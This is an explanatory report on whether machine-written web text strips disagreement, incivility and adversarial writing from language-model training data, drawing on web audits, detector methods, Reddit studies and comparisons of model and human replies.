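# Whether AI-Generated Web Text Removes the Disagreement and Hostility That Alignment Needs

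## The claim, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Developers show it an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the public web, and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. Until late 2022, people wrote most of the web's text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT made it easy to produce pages in bulk. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate that by mid-2025 roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote.

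AI-generated text has a reputation for being agreeable and uniform. Some people worry that as it fills the web, later models will train on less argument, rudeness and hostility than earlier models did. They would then have a poorer grasp of conflict and be harder to align, meaning harder to make behave as people intend. This worry combines several claims, and evidence for one rarely bears on the others.

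### From web page to model, and back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages, from data collection and curation through pretraining and post-training to release and later updates. Many developers keep their training data private. But the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, published everything for its Olmo 3 models, so readers of *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) can follow a web page through the whole process.

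The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that automated programs (crawlers) collect at intervals. It used 104 snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents in total, the last from December 2024. The team then began curation, the filtering, deduplication and rewriting that turns a crawl into training data. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and non-English pages, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

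A topic classifier next sorted the surviving pages into 24 subjects, and a quality classifier graded them within each subject. The quality classifier was trained to recognize good text using examples that included answers from a Reddit explainer forum and collections of chatbot conversations. The team then raised the share of science and software pages far above their natural level and repeated the highest-graded pages up to seven times. Any of these steps can change how much argument and insult remains, though none was designed to target either.

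Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text of the whole corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76.1% of them from Common Crawl. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue an angry forum thread as readily as an encyclopedia entry and has no consistent tone or behavior of its own.

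Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, much of it synthetic by design. One ingredient consists of question-and-answer flashcards made from Reddit material. The developers chose that text and knew what it was. Contamination is different: synthetic text enters the training data through web crawls without the developer choosing it. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "data contamination" for another problem, the leaking of test questions into training data.)

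Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right. Post-training is shorter than base training. For the largest Olmo 3 model, base training took about 47 days on the team's cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine.

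After a model is released, people use it to write articles, reviews and comments, and some of these end up on public pages that the next crawl collects. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose web data runs up to October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Models may also affect the data indirectly. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that people who rely on models may change how they write and decide before anyone records the result as "human" data. A developer who filtered out every synthetic page could not undo any such influence on the people who wrote the rest. Nobody has yet studied what happens when that altered human writing is used to train the next model.

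### Alignment, and three kinds of conflict text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to "use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Whose intentions count depends on the context: the developer's, the user's, or those of a community or society at large. In practice people expect an aligned assistant to tell a user who is wrong that they are wrong, to stay level when someone abuses it, and to refuse a swindler. Each of these could plausibly draw on familiarity with a different sort of text:

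- Disagreement disputes a claim or states a dissenting view, politely or not. "That trial had no control group, so it can't show that the drug works."
- Incivility is rude, insulting or hateful. "Only a moron would trust that trial."
- Adversarial text sets out to deceive, manipulate or provoke its reader, or to make a model misbehave. "Your account closes tonight unless you confirm your password here."

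Conflict text is the umbrella term for all three. They overlap, since a rude reply often contains a real objection, but they can also occur separately, as in the phishing line above, which is courteous. A corpus can therefore lose one and keep the others.

Most studies measure only one of the three, usually incivility. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) defines political incivility as "hostile, disrespectful, or contemptuous language" aimed at opponents, institutions or social groups. A blunt but respectful rebuttal doesn't meet this definition.

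Automatic measurement narrows things further. For years the standard tool was Perspective API, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity. It defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, as quoted in *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers built around the tool. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61, so they have often used the same notion of toxicity to select training data and to grade models' output. The service closes at the end of December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

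Toxicity scores are an unreliable measure even of incivility. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of news text and found the tool inadequate, partly because it tied incivility to words that merely name a social group. Hatefulness labels can miss political hostility. *Beyond Hate* (2026) re-examined a well-known collection of memes that earlier annotators had marked as hateful or not. Those annotators had marked as hateful more than 90% of the memes with religious or gender intolerance, but only 35% of those that delegitimised political opponents or called for their elimination. A filter trained on such labels would let through much political hostility, and a study that relied on them would undercount it.

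Incivility and disagreement can also move in opposite directions. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. Toxicity fell by about enough to move a typical comment into the mildest fifth, while liberal authors became more liberal and conservative authors more conservative. Comments that looked model-assisted tended to echo the post they answered, which hardened views among allies and softened disagreement between opponents. A researcher who measured only toxicity would have missed both the widening gap between the camps and the softer replies between them.

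### How its proponents put the worry

Dolezal and colleagues come closest to stating the full worry. They found that the web's text grew more alike in meaning and more positive in tone as the share of AI-generated text rose. They argue that online debate depends on "friction, debate, and the processing of diverse societal realities, including the negative ones", and that "an environment flooded with cheerful, homogenized text may marginalize human dissent". They add that future models will inevitably be trained on this less varied text.

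Their concern is mainly for public discussion. They think pretraining may be affected, but that "post-training and alignment stages will likely not be impacted", because those stages mostly use newly generated data or data from interactive environments. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) brings a related concern into AI safety. It argues that when models smooth away "deviance", everyone is harmed, minorities first, and knowledge eventually collapses. This harm is also to people and culture, and neither paper claims that blander text makes models harder to align.

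### The five links

Spelled out, the claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. New web text is increasingly synthetic.
2. Synthetic text carries less conflict than human text.
3. The loss survives curation.
4. Models trained on the result represent conflict worse.
5. Alignment suffers as a result.

The growth of synthetic text would be in doubt if detectors mistook much human writing for machine writing, or if synthetic sites, however numerous, supplied few of the words crawlers collect. Even if the growth is real, new pages are only part of a training set. Olmo 3's 104 snapshots go back to well before ChatGPT, and that older text is still available.

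The clearest test of the second link is to have people and models write the same kind of text on the same subjects, then count how often each disputes a claim, insults a reader or tries to deceive. Equal counts would refute the link. Sentiment is much easier to measure, but it is a weak substitute because a cheerful review can disagree with every other review on the page. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports that machine text is consistently more neutral than human text, while studies conflict on whether it is more positive or less negative.

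How much conflict a corpus loses is a matter of simple arithmetic. If a fraction *a* of the corpus is synthetic, and conflict text makes up a share *h* of the human part and *s* of the synthetic part, the overall share is

(1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *s*.

Suppose that a tenth of human text is conflict text, that synthetic text contains none, and that 35% of the corpus is synthetic. The share of conflict text then drops from 10% to 6.5%. That is a real reduction, but most of the share remains, even under the extreme assumption that synthetic text contains no conflict. If the synthetic pages are added to the human ones, they dilute the conflict text, lowering its share but not its amount. Replacement, in which people stop writing the arguments they used to write, would be more serious. The share of conflict in human text can also change. Törnberg and Chueri found that severe incivility in the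 tweets of parliamentarians in 26 countries roughly doubled between 2017 and 2022, from 2.7% to 5.8%.

Curation could break the chain in two ways. Developers might compensate for the loss by favouring older crawls or sources where people still argue. Or filters might already remove so much human conflict that synthetic pages have little left to displace. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), which compared human comments with model-written ones, gives some reason to suspect the second. It found that variety helps text survive curation but that "social discourse is not aligned with traditional notions of quality". A filter that looks for textbook-like prose would probably reject a quarrel in a comment section. If filters were already discarding most such quarrels before 2022, the blandness of newer pages changes the training data less than it seems to.

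The fourth link concerns what a model learns. To represent conflict well, a model needs internal activity that distinguishes, say, teasing from abuse or an honest request from a manipulative one, in a form the model can use. The obvious test is to train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, one with a realistic share of synthetic text and one with none, and compare how well they make such distinctions. If they did equally well, the fourth link would fail. The result probably depends heavily on the size of the synthetic share. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly trained models on model output and found that quality and diversity fell only once the synthetic share was high enough. Diversity is broader than conflict, so this finding is suggestive at best. Repeated training of this kind can end in model collapse, in which models lose rare content and then quality.

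Even if the first four links hold, alignment might not suffer. A model with a limited grasp of hostility might still be just as well behaved after post-training, since developers can deliberately supply arguments and attacks at that stage. Cleaner or kinder pretraining data might even help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the pretraining mix improved the alignment of the resulting models, which counts against the view that synthetic text is itself the problem. However, some researchers report that a measured amount of toxic pretraining text makes later alignment easier. No known experiment tests the whole chain, from synthetic web pages to a change in a model's alignment, so the case has to rest on separate studies of its parts.

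### What the web was a sample of

*The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), a Guardian essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer, gives reasons to doubt a premise of this worry, that the web before ChatGPT was a healthy baseline. Language models learn from writing and from scripted speech in films and television, but they have almost no access to unscripted conversation, which makes up most of the language people produce. Written language is also angrier than the rest, because people are crueller online than face to face. On the web "every flame war leaves an eternal written footprint", while a phone call in which the same two people make up leaves no written record.

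The essay compares this with how historians have misjudged the past by relying on what happened to survive. Cicero wrote a tenth of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Latin uses of the word "republic", so the Romans look more devoted to their republic than they may have been. Models could similarly make people seem more quarrelsome than they are. Schneier and Palmer think the skew affects even polite chatbots, because their stiff avoidance of aggression is a response to it.

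If the essay is right, online hostility before 2022 never reflected how people actually deal with one another, so a drop since then would not prove damage and might bring training data closer to ordinary human talk. This weakens the worry about incivility more than the worry about disagreement, because people also disagree face to face, and the web already held little record of those disagreements. A corpus with more insults than daily life could still help a model learn to recognise them, much as a medical student learns by seeing more illness than a typical person does. The essay offers an argument but no measurements, and it shares part of the worry, since it also predicts that models will train increasingly on one another's writing.

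## How much of the web is machine-written

Three research teams published audits of the open web in 2026, and their headline estimates of its synthetic share range from about 10% to about 35%. Much of the spread arises because the teams measured different things. Researchers can measure the synthetic share of text that appears in a given month (a flow) or of all text now online (a stock). The flow matters most to developers who want fresh pages, and the stock to those who train on whole crawls.

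### New websites

Dolezal and colleagues estimated how much of the text on new web pages is machine-written. They drew 33 monthly samples, covering August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps dated copies of web pages. For each month they aimed for 10,000 addresses that the Archive had first captured that month, with at most one per site so that heavily archived sites couldn't dominate. They extracted each page's main text and classified its longest paragraph, dropping the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. An old page that the Archive discovered late would count as new, which would lower the estimate slightly.

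To classify the paragraphs, the researchers compared four detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. They chose Pangram v3, a commercial service that sorts text into AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written. In their tests it made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, and its scores stayed the same when the text was embedded in a web page's code, which badly distorted the scores of two other detectors. (Pangram later gave the team a grant to cover its use.) This detector produced the 35% estimate for mid-2025, up from about zero before ChatGPT. False positives are unlikely to explain the rise, since the same detector found almost no AI text in the earliest samples.

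The team also surveyed 853 people, nearly all in the United States, about six popular beliefs on what AI text does to the web. Most respondents agreed with each belief. The team then tested each belief by correlating a monthly measure with the amount of AI text the detector found that month. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated, and the team counted anything below 0.05 as significant.

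| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and viewpoints narrow | Average semantic similarity between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Errors become more common | Share of factual claims that human checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Pages stop linking to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
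| Pages get longer and say less | How far a file-compression program shrinks the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences between pairs of pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first and third beliefs passed. The other four results are weak evidence of no effect, because with 33 values a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. The tests could easily have missed a modest loss of stylistic variety.

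Semantic similarity is the cosine between two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Texts with nothing in common score near 0 and identical texts score 1. Pairs of synthetic pages averaged 0.0701, a third higher than the 0.0526 average for pairs of other pages. Both averages are close to 0 because two random web pages have very little in common, whoever wrote them. Differences in text length alone can also change these scores.

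The gap in sentiment is much larger. Synthetic pages averaged a positive sentiment score of 0.7042, compared with 0.3400 for the rest. If human pages stayed at 0.34 while the synthetic share rose from zero to 35%, the average for all new pages would rise to about 0.47.

### What the tests can and cannot bear

The correlations are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The amount of AI text rose through almost the whole three-year period, so anything else that rose over those years would correlate with it, whatever the cause. The standard p-value calculation assumes that the months are independent observations, and Dolezal and colleagues did not adjust for a shared trend.

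*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. After ChatGPT's launch, posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell 18.3% relative to hobby communities (p = 0.002). But the same comparison at 66 earlier dates showed that these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year for at least five years. The drop is therefore weak evidence that people had taken their questions to a chatbot.

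The direct comparison between synthetic and other pages is less affected by this problem because it doesn't depend on a trend across months. But the two groups probably contain different kinds of page. A shop owner writing promotional copy has more reason to use a chatbot than someone airing a grievance, and promotional copy was already cheerful when people wrote it by hand. Nobody matched the pages by subject or purpose, so the 0.70 and 0.34 can't show how much of the cheerfulness comes from the model.

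The sentiment measure also covers only the first 500 characters of each text, about 80 words, which the team scored with a classifier trained on tweets. A page that opens with a friendly introduction and then criticizes someone's argument in detail would score as positive. The result supports the claim that new web pages have more cheerful openings than older ones, but it is much weaker evidence that they contain fewer objections.

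### Everything a crawl collects

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US-based Pew Research Center, measured how many existing web pages show signs of AI authorship. The researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all, and ran them through Open Pangram, a freely available relative of the commercial Pangram detector. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, or 9.6% before rounding, according to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026).

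Among pages in the same snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The two numbers are compatible because a crawl made in 2026 still collects pages from 2009. Suppose the detector flags 35% of pages written since ChatGPT and wrongly flags 1% of older ones, which is about the rate it showed on snapshots from before the launch. The overall figure then comes to 9.6% if roughly a quarter of the crawl is recent:

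0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 1% ≈ 9.5%.

The one-quarter figure is only an inference. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the feature, just 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random selection, because news sites and blogs usually date their articles while pages like a plumber's home page usually have no date. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' 35% is encouraging, but the two teams sampled different pages, a year apart, and both used detectors from the same company.

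A larger audit, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English-language pages, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's.

The difference is surprising, because both teams used Open Pangram on the same archive. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for false positives and false negatives. That correction can't explain the whole difference. If the true share were 33%, the detector would have had to miss nearly three-quarters of the synthetic pages to produce Pew's 10%, but it missed only a little over a quarter in tests on fully machine-written English. The teams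 also used different cut-offs for flagging a page. At Visokay and colleagues' cut-off, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% for Pew, which suggests that it also caught more lightly edited text in later years. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up a large part of the archive.

The corrected estimate rests mainly on one detector, Open Pangram, because Binoculars, a second detector added as an independent check, performed about as well as chance on real web pages. It also rests on an assumption about how much synthetic text Open Pangram misses, which nobody can measure directly because no one knows who wrote each page. The published margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore looks too narrow. A cautious reader might conclude that between a tenth and a third of the English pages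 in a mid-2026 crawl were synthetic.

### Where on the web it is growing

The two audits' results agree much more closely on which parts of the web have the most synthetic text. This table compares them by the ending of each site's address.

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.35% | 29.5% |
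| .org | 4.59% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.03% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.76% | 5.8% |

In both, the share of machine-written text is about twice as high on commercial sites as on .org sites, and far lower on university and government sites. Pew's university and government figures rest on little data. Its .gov sample for the half-year had 669 pages, so 0.76% is about five pages. In early 2021 the detector was already flagging 0.41% of .gov pages by mistake.

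Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by centrality, meaning how many well-connected sites link to them. Synthetic text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia, Yahoo and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group. The two least central groups hold 70.5% of pages and account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in synthetic text since late 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

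Pages like a roofer's home page seldom contained arguments or insults when people wrote them, so very little hostility is lost when a model writes them instead. These pages can still lower the share of conflict in a crawl as a whole. If synthetic text contained no conflict, a synthetic share of 24% would lower the share of conflict text from 10% to 7.6%.

The dilution should be smaller for models already trained on many years of crawls. Visokay and colleagues found that after January 2025 the synthetic share grew by 8.1 percentage points per year, which implies that it was about 11% at the start of that period. Olmo 3's snapshots stop just before then. At most 41 of them date from after 2021, and most of those are from before the share was close to 11%. However, these are shares of pages before curation, and the synthetic share of words used in training could be higher or lower.

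The proportion of all web text that is AI-generated will probably keep rising even if people stop increasing their use of AI. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. Even if that share stays flat, the overall proportion will rise as long as new pages contain a higher proportion of AI text than existing pages.

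### Why short comments are hard to classify

None of these audits covers the places where people argue most. Many social platforms block crawlers or require a login. Visokay and colleagues excluded short standalone posts and scored each page of many comments as a single document. Dolezal and colleagues used stricter rules. They took one address per site, so Reddit could supply at most one page, and they skipped addresses with more than three parts after the site name, which ruled out ordinary Reddit threads. They also took only the longest paragraph from each page, which would have discarded most of the replies in any other forum.

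Better sampling wouldn't fully solve this, because detectors need length. Fast-DetectGPT, which both of the Reddit studies below use, shows why. It runs a text through a small language model and checks how probable the model finds each token. Let *ℓ* be the log-probability of the actual token, *m* the average log-probability the model would expect at that position, and *v* the variance around that average. The score is

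*d* = Σ(*ℓ* − *m*) / √(Σ*v*),

with both sums running over all the tokens. Machine-written text tends to stick to probable words, so each token adds a small positive amount to the top of the fraction. Over *n* tokens the top grows in proportion to *n*, while the bottom, which represents random variation, grows only with √*n*. The evidence therefore increases roughly with √*n*, and a 400-token post provides about four times as much of it as a 25-token reply.

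Pangram works differently because it was trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing, but short texts give it little evidence too. Dolezal and colleagues tested Binoculars, a relative of Fast-DetectGPT that uses two language models, on passages of one to ten words. It caught 61.6% of the machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. On passages of 11 to 50 words, it caught 96.6% of the machine-written ones but still flagged 17.9% of the human ones.

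Machine-written comments were also harder to detect than machine-written posts in one study. Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models write posts and replies to match 300 real Reddit posts from before ChatGPT, then tested whether Fast-DetectGPT could separate them from human writing. For posts, the chance that the detector gave a random machine text a higher score than a random human one was between 0.875 and 0.966, depending on the model, where 0.5 is a coin toss. For comments, it was 0.794 with GPT-4o and between 0.552 and 0.664 with the other three models. Length may not be the only reason for the gap, because the study excluded texts under 200 characters. The detector processes a reply without the post it answers, so a word that was predictable in context can look surprising, and surprising words count as a sign of a human author.

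Errors do the most damage where synthetic text is rare. The usual correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a detector flags 2% of a forum's comments and catches 70% of synthetic ones, the true synthetic share is about 1.4% if it wrongly flags 1% of human comments, but zero if it wrongly flags 2%. Researchers rarely know the false-alarm rate to within a percentage point. Visokay and colleagues set the detector Open Pangram to a false-alarm rate of 1% on a standard collection of human English text, but it flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period that mixed English with another language. Site templates seem to have triggered these flags. Detectors also tend to flag people who write in a second language, which makes comparisons between communities risky.

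### Synthetic text on Reddit

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 large Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. To keep false alarms low, the study considered only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million, and counted a comment as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT put the probability at 99% or more.

Discussion forums had the least machine-written text. Their highest monthly share was 1.28%, in the main politics forum in September 2023. By comparison, a science question forum reached 6.33%, a men's fashion forum 7.69%, and a forum for teenagers 8.46%. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people who come to argue want to express their own views, and so have little use for a chatbot. The few machine-written comments in the discussion forums scored lower for conflict than the human ones.

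These figures are probably too low. Lowering the detector's threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate, and the data stop in 2024, before much of the growth on the wider web. The length rule also removed most of the quick retorts and insults in online quarrels, so the study doesn't show who writes those. For the teenagers' forum, the figure may be too high. The detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT, and the researchers found missing punctuation and heavy repetition in them. They attributed this to primitive text generators, but teenagers can also write repetitively, and a detector that looks for predictable words would flag their comments too.

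Other work points to a similar level. La Cava and colleagues cite an estimate by Sun and colleagues that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated, compared with around 40% on the publishing site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora. Reddit therefore seems to have had unusually little AI-generated text, even among sites where ordinary users write the content.

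Ibrahim and Zaki studied a later period, using average detector scores for communities instead of labelling individual comments. They compared the change in average score between 2021–22 and 2024–25 in communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, tax and computer repair, with the change in hobby communities. If a detector always misjudges a certain kind of writer, it adds the same error to both periods, so the error cancels out. Across 274,411 posts, machine-like writing increased by two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

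The 223,775 comments tested showed no such difference. Fast-DetectGPT indicated a relative fall of 5.7 points in the advice communities. Binoculars, the better detector on comments, indicated a fall of less than one point, with a margin of error that includes zero. The method would have missed an equal increase in synthetic comments in both kinds of community, and neither detector could reliably identify replies written by two of the four test models. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore present their numbers as limits on the difference between communities and decline to estimate how much synthetic text Reddit contains.

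In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posting in Reddit's advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. By 2024–25 it was 24% higher, although changes in how Google displayed Reddit's pages may account for some of that. An extra two or three percentage points of machine-written posts is too little to hide a large departure of human authors, so synthetic text seems to be diluting human writing in these communities rather than replacing it. People evidently kept asking strangers for help. None of the 151 communities in the study is a political forum, so the study doesn't show whether people also kept arguing as much as before.

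## How machine-written text handles conflict

The few machine-written comments that La Cava and colleagues found in Reddit's discussion forums scored lower for conflict than the human ones. But those comments may have answered milder posts or come from milder people. A fairer test gives people and models the same post to answer.

### The same threads, continued by a model

In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran this test on 120 Reddit threads about technology, gaming, entertainment and relationships. The threads date from before ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote the original comments. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 continue each thread for 15 comments, adding each comment to the thread before the model wrote the next.

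In one version the model had no information about who it was supposed to be. In another it took on personas, each combining an age group, a gender and one of 17 writing styles that the team had identified among real Reddit users. The team scored the results with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and did the same for the 48,315 human comments in the original threads. It also scored 485 threads from Moltbook, a Reddit-like network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. (An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions.)

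| Average | Human Reddit | GPT-5.2, no persona | GPT-5.2, personas | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Words per comment | 34 | 79 | 36 | 68 |
| Semantic similarity within a thread | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

Personas brought the comments' length close to the human average but barely changed their toxicity, which stayed at about a third of the human figure. Providing more human comments as context also made little difference. Without a persona, GPT-5.2's toxicity was only 0.012 higher when it was given 25 human comments than when it was given the post alone, while its average gap from the human commenters was 0.080.

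The Moltbook column is a less direct comparison because its agents were discussing other subjects. Detoxify also gives higher scores to text with swear words, so friendly profanity probably accounts for part of the human score. None of the four Reddit subjects is politics, where many online quarrels take place.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users on X, Bluesky and Reddit's main politics forum. A classifier could tell these replies from human ones at least 85% of the time. A second classifier, built to show which features distinguished the two, relied heavily on toxicity scores on all three platforms. Expressions of affection and optimism also differed, as did words related to aggression on Reddit. These results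 confirm that models get the emotional tone of online argument wrong, but they don't show whether the replies were too harsh or too mild.

### Replies to an insult

A comment can score low on toxicity whether or not it objects to anything. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, come closer to measuring disagreement, because every reply in their task was supposed to disagree. They collected 853 offensive Twitter comments about news articles, each with another user's reply. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 to write counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge or condemn hateful comments. Annotators sorted the human replies and a set of model replies by strategy.

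| Strategy | Human replies | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Questioning the comment | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Denouncing the comment as hateful | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Presenting facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| Positive tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |

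Questioning, exposing hypocrisy, denouncing, correcting and warning are ways to challenge a comment without abuse or jokes. Together they make up 50% of the human replies and 54% of the model replies. So the models challenged people about as often as other people did, but replaced much of the hostility and sarcasm with courtesy. The percentages are uncertain because annotators often disagreed about which strategy a reply used.

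Toxicity averaged 0.13 for the human replies and between 0.04 and 0.06 for the four models' replies. The model replies also varied much less in meaning, scoring between 0.58 and 0.66 on a measure of this variety, compared with 0.90 for the human replies.

The three OpenAI models scored slightly higher than people on argument. A classifier that recognises argumentative text gave their replies averages between 0.16 and 0.28, compared with 0.14 for the human replies and 0.10 for Llama 3's. A separate measure of how well a reply counters the original comment produced the same ordering. The model replies averaged 46 words, more than twice the human average, which left more room for reasons.

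Some of that space went to filler, such as a typical reply that urged "let's keep our conversation respectful and productive", which would fit almost any argument and disputes no specific claim. The models' replies were more varied when the researchers gave them a few human examples and named a strategy. When the researchers asked for hostile language, GPT-4's toxicity rose to 0.123, close to the average for all the human replies, but GPT-4o-mini's reached only 0.058. GPT-4 could evidently write rude replies but seldom did unless the prompt asked for them.

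### Why post-training favours agreement

Nearly all synthetic text on the web presumably comes from post-trained assistants, because few people use base models. When developers post-train an assistant on human preferences, they usually train a second model to predict which answers human raters will choose, then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Raters tend to favour answers that are courteous and that agree with them. In one small illustration, Lin and colleagues asked people to imagine they had posted an offensive comment, then showed them a model's reply and the reply a real person had sent. Of these evaluators, 77.4% said the model's reply would convince them more.

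Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. In the standard mathematical treatment, the trained model gives an answer *y* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*),

where *p*(*y*) is the answer's probability before this stage, *r*(*y*) is its predicted rating, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model objects bluntly 30% of the time and gently 70% of the time, raters score the gentle answer one point higher, and *β* is 0.5. Training then divides the odds of a blunt answer by e², or about 7.4, and its share falls from 30% to about 5%. The raters needn't have disliked the blunt answer, only liked it a little less.

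A similar calculation explains why answers become more alike. People often find familiar wording easier to read and may rate it higher as a result. If an answer's rating includes a bonus of *α* × ln *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is its original probability, its new probability is proportional to *p*(*y*) raised to the power 1 + *α*/*β*, before any other preference is counted. With a power of 3, a 70–30 split between two answers becomes 93–7, even if raters consider both equally polite and correct.

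Comparisons of models before and after post-training fit this account. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, the versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus that had not been trained to follow instructions wrote the replies that were hardest to tell from human ones. A much larger Llama model did not write more convincingly human replies than the small ones, so limited capability is probably not the main reason for the difference. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review earlier research and conclude that it has most consistently identified post-training as the main cause of flattened output. They add that some narrowing is intended, since a model that no longer produces abuse and errors has a smaller range of output.

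### Models that imitate hostile people

Some prompts undo much of this politeness. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek imitate 1,186 real X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same posts those users had answered. The researchers counted a reply as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.6. About 5% of the human replies were toxic by this measure.

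When the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, all six models wrote few toxic replies. When it gave the user's biography and 30 of their tweets, toxicity increased, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. The team also compared the toxicity of each model reply with that of the 30 tweets in its prompt. A faithful imitation would be more toxic than the user's typical tweet about half the time. Nearly all the models exceeded that rate, and many replies from Google's models were at least as toxic as the worst of the 30 tweets.

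The models also exaggerated political allegiance. When DeepSeek's model imitated politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral if it was given only their leaning, but just 13% were neutral if it was given their tweets. Nudo and colleagues think the models caricature people by exaggerating their most noticeable traits.

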